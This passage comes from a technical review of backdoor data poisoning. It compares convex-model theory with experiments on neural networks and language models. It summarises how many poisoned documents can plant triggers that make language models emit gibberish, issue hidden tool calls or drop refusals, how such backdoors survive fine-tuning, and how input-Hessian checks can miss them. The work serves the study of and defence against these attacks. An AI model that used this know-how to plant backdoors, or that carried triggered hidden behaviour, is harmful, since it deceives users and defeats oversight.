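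They also trained a network in both ways on artificial data and on three sets of images. A weaker trigger was enough for the network that learned features, at every share of poisoned data. But they checked the two scaling laws only on the single unit, using Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances as the images. They also write that a trigger can be weaker along a direction in which the clean data vary a lot, which contradicts their own formula. The formula makes the required strength proportional to the standard deviation along the trigger, so the trigger can be weakest along the direction with the least variance, as in the theory for linear classifiers.

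An owner who sets a safety limit using convex theory could therefore underestimate the attacker. Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for a recent finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training data. The mechanism explains the finding only in part. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the data grow a hundredfold, the poisoned fraction φ falls by a factor of 100, and under their law the trigger must still be about three times stronger.

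### Poison that hides from the input Hessian

The owner of a linear classifier can look for a backdoor in the input Hessian. Granziol worked out when the same check fails for kernel ridge regression. Suppose that m poisoned examples lie close together at a point z and dominate the score near a triggered test input x₀. They move its score towards the attacker's label by

Δ = k(x₀, z) · m / (nλ + m·k(z, z))

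The part of the curvature that could reveal the trigger is the squared length of the gradient of the score, which equals

Δ² · ‖∇k(x₀, z)‖² / k(x₀, z)²

For a linear kernel, the fraction that multiplies Δ² is 1/‖z‖² when x₀ = z, so an effective backdoor has to leave some curvature. For an RBF kernel of width ℓ (γ = 1/(2ℓ²)), the fraction is r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between x₀ and z, so it approaches zero as x₀ approaches z.

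With 50 poisoned examples and nλ = 10, the score of a triggered input at distance ℓ from the poison shifts by 0.51, and the curvature there is 0.26/ℓ². At a tenth of that distance, the shift rises to 0.83 but the curvature falls to 0.007/ℓ². The poisoned points raise the score around them into a smooth hill, and the closer input is near the top, where the slope is almost zero. Granziol's calculation leaves out the hill's own curvature, which is also part of the Hessian. At the top, that curvature is equal in all directions, so it doesn't reveal the trigger's direction either.

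The vanishing curvature is a property of the RBF kernel and does not occur with the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network without bias terms, although Granziol describes kernel ridge regression as an exact model of wide networks. Multiplying the input of such a ReLU network by c > 0 multiplies its output by c, whatever its weights, so the kernel satisfies k(cx, z) = c·k(x, z). Moving x directly away from the origin therefore changes k at a rate of k/‖x‖, so the gradient of k is at least that long. The curvature is then at least Δ²/‖x₀‖², as it is for a linear kernel when x₀ and z coincide.

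Whether the result applies to real networks depends on their learned features. Poisoned images of different objects are not close together in pixel space, but the distances measured on CIFAR-10 show that a trained network can map them into a small region. Granziol doesn't quantify how much the remaining spread within that region matters. The network experiments do show the predicted kind of delay. As the poison share rose, attacks became effective before the trigger appeared in the leading direction of the input Hessian. In some runs the trigger was most visible in the second or third direction, so an owner who looked only at the first would have missed it.

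Granziol's defence adds a penalty, of strength κ, on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the kernel model, this limits how much the score can change over short distances. For a linear kernel, it amounts to a stronger ridge penalty. For an RBF kernel, it acts like a larger ℓ, or a smaller γ, which also weakened the backdoor in Cinà and colleagues' experiments with kernel SVMs. Granziol proved that a larger κ always reduces the number of independent patterns that the kernel model can fit, and he concludes that any gain in safety worsens the fit. The theorem concerns fit to the training data, so accuracy on new data need not fall.

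In the network tests, accuracy did fall. These results are for 2% poison, with randomly cropped and flipped training images:

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 79% | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 7% | 79% | 71% |

Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off, but the table gives only weak support for this. Training for 450 epochs (passes through the training data) with the heaviest penalty gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as training for 90 epochs with the middle one. The extra training mostly undid the effect of the penalty.

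### One poisoned example in a ReLU network

Peinemann and colleagues extended their one-poison theorem from linear models to ReLU networks by following how the network's output changes during training. For squared loss and very small training steps, the score of the poisoned point z, which has the label 1, changes at the rate

(1 − f(z)) · k(z, z) + Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · k(z, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the clean examples. This equation is exact, because k here is the neural tangent kernel at the current weights, not at the initial ones. The first term pulls the score towards 1. The clean examples can pull against it. In a network without bias terms, multiplying the length of z by ten multiplies k(z, z) by 100 but each k(z, xᵢ) only by ten. A long enough poisoned point therefore wins, just as it does in the linear SVM.

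To calculate how long it must be, Peinemann and colleagues need to know what happens to lengths and angles as inputs pass through the network. They build on earlier results about wide layers with random weights. Such a layer, followed by ReLU, roughly halves the squared length of every input. It also changes the angle θ between two inputs in a predictable way, so that the new cosine is close to

cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

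Two inputs at right angles are about 71°, 60° and 53° apart after the first, second and third layers, so they remain distinguishable but are no longer perpendicular. Clean examples have no effect on a poisoned point along an unused direction in a linear model, but in a network they affect it from the second layer on. The length the theorem requires therefore grows with the amount of clean data, even when the direction is unused.

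Using the backdoor relies on the same scaling property. For a multiple c of the poisoned point added to a clean input x,

f(x + cz) = c · f(z + x/c)

For large c, z + x/c is close to z, so its score is close to f(z), which training has made positive. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance within R/c of z, and no clean input x is longer than R, then c·f(z + x/c) is at least c·f(z) − LR. With f(z) = 0.5, L = 2 and R = 1, c·f(z + x/c) is non-negative for every clean input when c is at least 4.

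These steps need conditions that ordinary networks may not meet. Most networks have bias terms, so multiplying an input by c doesn't multiply the output by c, and a positive score at z doesn't guarantee a positive score at larger multiples of z. The weights must stay within a known distance of their random starting values, or the results about angles no longer hold. The attacker must also know L, a property of the finished network, before choosing how strong to make the trigger. Peinemann and colleagues describe the result as most relevant to very wide networks whose weights barely move.

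The width the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of a measure of how spread out the data are, divided by the fourth power of the error allowed in the lengths. For data that fill a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions and an allowed error of 0.1, this gives more than ten million units per layer, ignoring constants. The network tested on MNIST and on a data set of forest types had layers of 512, 256 and 64 units, and the widest layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 2,048. One poisoned example was enough to plant a working backdoor in each network. The attack evidently works far outside the theorem's conditions, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

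### Nearly linear backdoors in trained networks

The last link starts from networks after ordinary training. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), noticed that a network learns a backdoor within the first few epochs and the ordinary task more slowly. They therefore treated training as two stages, with weights θ_b after the backdoor stage and θ_c after the clean stage, and applied the first-order expansion around θ_b to a triggered input x:

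f(x; θ_c) ≈ f(x; θ_b) + ∇f(x; θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b)

If the gradient is perpendicular to the weight change in the clean stage, the second term is zero and the backdoor survives. The two-feature example meets this condition exactly, because clean inputs never change the trigger weight w₂.

To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 13 attacks and measured the angle between the average gradient on clean images and that on triggered images. They also measured linearity. For this they picked out the neurons most active on poisoned images, added random noise to the inputs of each layer and checked how well a linear function predicted the change in its outputs. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. These are some of the scores after 100 epochs:

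| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 79° | 0.99 |
| Blend | Pattern mixed into the image | 73° | 1.00 |
| SIG | Fence-like stripes | 72° | 0.77 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 65° | 0.82 |
| Reflection | Reflection mixed into the image | 61° | 0.88 |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 |
| None | | 42° | 0.47 |

Seven of the 13 attacks, including all the patch attacks tested, scored above 0.9 for linearity. The other six scored lower, which is a reason not to treat every backdoor as a linear component. The Composite attack, whose trigger consists of features that also occur in clean images, scored hardly higher for orthogonality than a network with no backdoor.

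Zhang and colleagues also use "orthogonal" loosely. Following an earlier convention for deep networks, they count angles of about 70° as orthogonal, but two gradients at 70° have a cosine of 0.34. The scores depend on how the attacker trains the model. WaNet scored 0.82 with its original training procedure and 0.93 to 0.95 when they used its trigger without that procedure.

A high linearity score describes how a trained network responds to small changes, but it doesn't make the training convex, so it gives no formula for how the backdoor depends on the poison share or on regularisation. The score helps to explain which defences work. Methods that look for a separate group of poisoned inputs, or that remove a few suspicious neurons, tended to succeed against orthogonal and linear attacks and fail against the others. The Reflection attack kept a success rate of at least 27% after each of the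 four methods meant to remove a backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, took up the two-stage view and reported that defences still work poorly against attacks that score low on either measure. They also found that removal is often superficial. A few epochs of further training on data with a small number of poisoned images brought attack success back above 80% in most cases, while clean networks resisted the same training. Abad and colleagues found that after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other input patterns that push the features in the same direction still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They computed these patterns with the kind of search that produces adversarial examples, so some of this success may come from weaknesses that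 a clean network would share.

Removing the suspected component and measuring the effect is a more direct test of linearity. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, did this for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. Using the known trigger, they averaged the difference between a network's internal activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images, which gave one direction per network. They then changed the weights so that no layer could output anything along that direction. Across 33 networks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method failed only for a blended pattern on CIFAR-100. The attacks it removed included WaNet, which had a modest linearity score in the earlier study.

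The single direction did not exist at every depth. When a trigger is a fixed pattern, the early layers of these networks represent its parts differently in different squares of the image. In those layers, adding the average shift for all the squares at once was enough to activate the backdoor, but adding it only to the summary that the network uses for its final answer had almost no effect. The summary began to carry the trigger within a span of two or three layers, and the location of that span depended on the attack.

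## Which findings hold in neural networks

In convex classifiers, a large λ often prevented the model from learning a backdoor, with little loss of accuracy. Deep networks have no single setting with the same effect. To test the role of complexity in networks, Cinà and colleagues varied network size and the number of training epochs, both of which they expected to increase complexity.

### Complexity and the backdoor slope

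They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on all ten classes of Imagenette. The attacker wanted the network to assign triggered images of each class to the next class in the list. To measure the backdoor learning slope, they trained each network once without poison and once with a weight of h on the poisoned images, then divided the change in loss on triggered test images by h.

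| Network | Poison | Epochs | Slope, h = 0.01 | Slope, h = 1 | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.903 | 42% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.928 | 53% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.917 | 72% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.938 | 81% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.919 | 88% | 95.7% |
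| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.938 | 89% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.923 | 94% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.940 | 95% | 98.9% |

Larger networks and longer training both helped the attacker, in line with the convex results, although at 15% poison the number of epochs hardly mattered. Both also raised clean accuracy. None of these networks matches the best one's accuracy while resisting the backdoor, so the table doesn't reproduce the region where Cinà and colleagues found convex classifiers to be both accurate and resistant.

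It is also unclear whether complexity caused the differences. A ResNet-50 differs from a ResNet-18 in the quality of its pretrained features as well as in size. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, the usual pretraining data for these networks, so they could probably do most of the clean task before fine-tuning. Forty more epochs may simply have given them more time to learn the trigger.

The slope barely ranks these networks by attack success. At h = 0.01, a ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs has a slope of 0.9955 with either poison share, yet the attack succeeds on 42% of triggered images with one share and 88% with the other. This is partly because the arctangent squeezes large values together. A slope of 0.9955 means the loss initially falls at a rate of about 140, and a slope of 0.9992 means a rate of about 800. At h = 1, the slopes rank the networks correctly within each training length.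 However, h = 1 means training on the poison at full weight, and an owner who has done that can simply count how many triggered images change class.

### Why influence functions are unstable in deep networks

Cinà and colleagues used two training runs instead of the exact derivative because the derivative is unstable in deep networks. They cite a 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi for this. The formula for the derivative assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither assumption has to hold in a neural network.

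The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights, a and b, and outputs the score ab. Suppose it is trained on one example with label 1 and loss ½(1 − ab)², and training stops early at a = b = 0.5, where the score is 0.25. The gradient is −0.375 for each weight, so counting the example more heavily in training would increase both weights and bring the score closer to 1.

The Hessian at this point has a curvature of 0.75 in one direction and −0.25 in the direction that raises both weights together. The influence function divides by this negative curvature, which reverses the sign of its estimate. It therefore predicts that giving the example more weight in training would lower both network weights, at a rate of 1.5 per unit of extra weight, and make the network fit the example worse.

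The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature. The predicted rate is +7.5 with a constant of 0.3 and +0.5 with a constant of 1. Both have the right sign, but the first is 15 times the second, and the analyst chooses the constant. Damping also changes what is estimated. The result is an estimate of how the weights would shift if something held them near their current values, whereas retraining a network from a new starting point may lead to entirely different weights.

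### Trigger strength and direction

For linear classifiers, a stronger training trigger raises clean accuracy, but it raises attack success only up to a point. Flynn and colleagues repeated their logistic regression experiment with a ResNet-18, using the same photographs, patch and trigger strengths and training for 50 epochs at each strength. Clean accuracy again rose with the strength of the training trigger, and attack success peaked and then declined.

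One cause identified in linear models, the flattening of the log loss, applies directly to networks. A network trained on bright patches can also learn a unit that switches on only when the patch is bright enough, and the network would then ignore a faint patch. A linear classifier can't do this, because its response to the trigger is proportional to the trigger's strength. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Plotting one trained network's score against the trigger's strength at test time would help tell them apart, because a unit with a threshold would produce a bend.

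Flynn and colleagues also tested the prediction that triggers work best along directions in which the clean data vary least. They kept the trigger's strength at 0.5 in training and in use, and pointed it along 20 directions covering the full range of variances in the images. Low-variance directions gave the most successful attacks on the ResNet-18 as well. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the low-variance directions are mostly fine patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next.

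This tests the shape of the effects well, but not their size, because the theory gives no formula for a ResNet. Flynn and colleagues leave non-convex models to future work.

### Poison share and learning rate

Flynn and Granziol's theory for ridge regression predicts that attack success rises steeply with the poison share and then levels off. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* they report the same shape for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They also trained a residual network with 110 layers on CIFAR-10, at two learning rates:

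| Poison share | Accuracy, rate 0.01 | Attack success, rate 0.01 | Accuracy, rate 0.03 | Attack success, rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84.9% | 2.4% | 88.9% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 84.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 84.1% | 90.2% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 88.7% | 98.6% |

The theory also predicts that when the poison share is small, success grows in proportion to it. The results at the lower learning rate don't fit this. There, tripling the poison from 50 images (0.1%) to 150 (0.3%) raised success about thirtyfold. This looks more like the threshold in the two-feature example, where the attack fails until the poison outweighs the evidence for the true class. The proportional prediction comes from random data, which has no such evidence.

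The learning rate makes an even larger difference at 0.1% poison. Theories that assume training reaches a unique minimum cannot explain this, because the learning rate of a convex classifier affects only how quickly it reaches that minimum. The explanation need not involve non-convexity, though, because a linear classifier shows the same effect when training stops before the minimum.

In the two-feature example, let T be the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, a measure of how far training has gone. The class weight w₁ soon reaches about 1. The trigger weight w₂ learns much more slowly, because only the poisoned examples affect it. With a negligible penalty,

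t·w₂ ≈ 2(1 − e^(−φt²T))

and the attack works once this exceeds 1, which requires φt²T to be above about 0.69. With t = 1, a poison share of 0.1% needs T of about 690 and a share of 0.3% needs about 230.

The CIFAR-10 training ran for 210 epochs, with batches of 128 images and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, so T was about 300 at the lower rate and 900 at the higher one. With these values, the attack on a linear classifier would fail at 0.1% poison with the lower rate and succeed in the other cases, as happened in the network. The close match in the numbers is luck, since t = 1 is an arbitrary choice and the network is not linear. But the lower rate also reduced the network's clean accuracy by about four points, which suggests that training was incomplete and makes a low learning rate a poor defence.

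Flynn and Granziol report that lower weight decay (the form the ridge penalty takes in network training) also reduced attack success at ordinary learning rates and small poison shares. This agrees with their ridge regression result and contradicts what Cinà and colleagues found for convex classifiers, but it may be a different effect. Residual networks usually rescale each layer's outputs, so shrinking a layer's weights doesn't change what the layer computes, but it does make each training step larger relative to the weights. Lower weight decay would then act like a lower learning rate and slow the learning of the trigger.

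### Reading the trigger from larger networks

For softmax regression on digits, the trigger stood out in the leading direction of the input Hessian. Flynn and Granziol found that it was harder to identify on CIFAR-10 and harder still on ImageNet.

They also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to answer harmful questions only when the prompt contained a password. They ranked the model's roughly 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) by their size in the leading direction. The password's five tokens ranked between about 30,000 and 49,000 in a clean model, and between 57 and 97 in the poisoned one. This change is easy to notice for someone who knows the password or has a clean model for comparison. Anyone else would first have to look through more than 50 other tokens, the largest at least 40 times as prominent as any part of the password.

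### One poisoned example in a network

The one-poison result for linear models also held in the ReLU networks that Peinemann and colleagues tested. The single poisoned example made up 0.1% of the 1,000 training digits and 0.002% of the 50,000 training photographs.

The result is less alarming because the trigger is long. In a network without bias terms, a long enough trigger determines the score almost by itself, so even a clean network would give nearly every input the same label after a long enough random vector was added. The poisoned example lets the attacker choose that label and use a shorter vector. Peinemann and colleagues therefore also ran the clean networks on the triggered inputs as a baseline.

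The trigger for the photographs was so long that adding it would probably push most pixel values outside the range an image file can store. Word counts have no such fixed range, and a much shorter trigger was enough for Spambase. The one-poison result therefore seems more relevant to tables of measurements and word counts than to images.

### Number or share

Manoj and Blum proved that the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues found something similar for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, and the number of poisoned documents required stayed nearly constant. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

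*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an attack in which about 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, were enough to make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 were generally too few. In the largest run, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data. The paper cautions that gibberish is a simple target, and that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

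The theorem doesn't explain this result, however. The number of examples it gives grows with the VC dimension of the model class, and the larger models in these experiments have far more capacity than the smaller ones. The theorem would therefore allow the number needed to rise with model size, whereas Souly and colleagues found almost no change. The two don't contradict each other, because the theorem only says how many examples are enough, and fewer may work. The theorem also assumes a learner that fits every training example it can, and language models don't fit their training text perfectly.

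The linear classifier that stops early offers a simpler account. Suppose it trains for a fixed number of passes over n examples, with learning rate η and batch size B. One pass takes n/B steps, so T = ηn/B for each pass. With P poisoned examples the share is φ = P/n, and therefore

φT = ηP/B

for each pass. The n cancels. A larger training set dilutes the poison, but it also means more training steps, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Whether the attack works then depends on the number of poisoned examples, as long as the learning rate and batch size stay the same. Training to the minimum with a fixed λ brings back the dependence on the share. Language models are far from linear, so this shows only that a constant number is what one would expect from a limited number of passes.

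*SilentCall* (2026) directly tested whether the success of a backdoor in fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. The attack made Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, issue hidden tool calls (requests to outside software). The 161 training runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share.

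This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the test is much narrower than that of Souly and colleagues. The clean data also helped hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With fewer clean examples, models were more likely to misbehave without the trigger.

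The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour and the model. It took 250 documents to produce gibberish and about 1,000 examples to produce hidden tool calls. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried several attacks on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern with size. Attacks that made a model misclassify text worked almost perfectly on the smallest models and strongly at 7, 12 and 70 billion parameters, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that removed a model's refusals did well on that model. The convex theories describe a classifier by a few numbers, such as λ and the variance along the trigger, and nothing in them corresponds to this kind of difference between models.

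### Poison and the quality of clean text

A backdoor in an unused direction leaves a linear classifier's clean behaviour unchanged. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how far language models depart from this. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a user's message with a fixed trigger and a reply that was either random text or a French translation of an English document.

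Halder and colleagues studied how much these documents harm a model's general ability, using larger poison shares than backdoor studies do. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The documents could also have planted a backdoor, but the study did not measure attack success.

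The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison share. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. Some of the increase occurs because, when the total number of tokens is fixed, every poisoned token displaces a clean one. The poisoned model therefore learns from less clean text, even if the poison doesn't interfere with that learning.

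The fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models don't produce one. Suppose a share ε of the training data in the two-feature example has false labels and no trigger. With no penalty, w₁ = 1 − 2ε, and the clean loss rises in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds whenever the loss depends smoothly enough on ε and the clean model is at a proper minimum. A small amount of poison then moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that movement. A tenth as much poison would therefore raise the clean loss by about a hundredth as much.

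A version of ridge regression that caps the influence of each example at a threshold τ gives other exponents. In the clean data, a few rare examples are very large and carry much of the signal. A low cap discards that signal, but a high cap gives the poison more influence. The best cap balances these two effects and rises as the poison share falls, which produces the fractional exponents.

Let q describe how rare large examples are, with a larger q meaning rarer. If the number of features per sample stays fixed, a poisoned example dominates the few coordinates it hits. With a cap of τ, the damage is the sum of a term τ^(−q) from the lost signal and a term ετ² from the poison. The best cap makes these terms equal, so the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If samples are plentiful, every coordinate receives a little poison among many clean examples, and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

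For q = 2 these powers are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage about threefold in the first case and tenfold in the second. As with clean accuracy and trigger strength, the result depends on the number of features per sample, and a theory that assumes unlimited data would not capture this effect.

Halder and colleagues connect the ridge model to language models by treating limited training time as the cap. A model trained for a time T learns directions of high curvature and leaves flat ones mostly unlearned, which is also why the trigger weight lagged in the two-feature example. Their account requires the network to have many nearly flat directions, and they found evidence of this in a model with 168 million parameters. They present this connection as a hypothesis, and it is still unknown how the power law behaves at very small poison shares.

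### Further training on clean data

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. In the two-feature example at t = 1 and λ = 0.01, the poisoned classifier has w₁ = 0.97 and w₂ = 1.79. If the owner removes the poisoned data and continues training without weight decay, w₁ rises to 1 but w₂ stays at 1.79, because clean data never change it. A negative example with the trigger then still scores +0.79, however long training continues.

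With weight decay, the trigger weight shrinks as e^(−λT) because nothing in the data counteracts the decay. At λ = 0.01, the attack stops working after T reaches about 59, or some 590 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Clean data can also shrink this weight if they vary in the trigger direction. If feature 2 had a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean data, its variance of 0.01 would shrink w₂ as fast as this weight decay. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the attack would fail after T of about 2. So a backdoor lasts longest in the directions that are best for planting it.

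Measurements on language models look quite different. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports how often a backdoor worked at 0.1% poison after each stage of training, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded:

| Stage | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on text that included the poison | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 22.5% |
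| Preference training (DPO) on better and worse answers | 24.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 20.0% |

Fine-tuning made the attack about a hundred times more successful, which clean training cannot do in the two-feature example. The success rate then barely fell over the next two stages. A likely reason for the increase is that a pre-trained model can't yet act as an agent, so it can't carry out the hidden behaviour until fine-tuning teaches it how. A test of the pre-trained model would therefore have found almost no sign of the attack.

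These figures come from one training run, and the later stages are much shorter than pre-training. They don't show whether billions of further tokens of clean text would remove the backdoor, which is the case the two-feature example describes. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage.

### Behaviour with no linear counterpart

Gu and colleagues used one trigger to make a network label inputs from each class as the next class, and inputs from the last class as the first. A linear classifier can't do this, because a trigger adds the same amounts to its class scores for every input. The amount added would have to be larger for each class than for the one before it, and also larger for the first class than for the last, which is impossible.

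Networks can also respond to semantic triggers, which depend on what a prompt is about and not on a particular token. In ToxScreen, semantic and single-token triggers removed refusals in 72% to 82% of cases on models with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters. A linear classifier on word counts can approximate a topic by adding up the weights of typical words, but it gives each word the same weight in every sentence, so it can't tell when the same words mean something else. It could use a trigger that depends on that difference only if an earlier network had already turned the meaning into a feature.

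The order of the training data can also affect a language model, but it doesn't change the final weights of a convex classifier trained to its minimum. A language model usually sees each document only once or a few times, and a backdoor from an early document has more time to fade than one from a late document. Souly and colleagues varied the placement of the poison for this reason. Even a linear model would be sensitive to the order if it saw each example once. With weight decay at rate λ, the effect of an early poisoned example shrinks by a factor of e^(−λT) over the remaining training time T, so an attacker who could choose would place the poison near the end.
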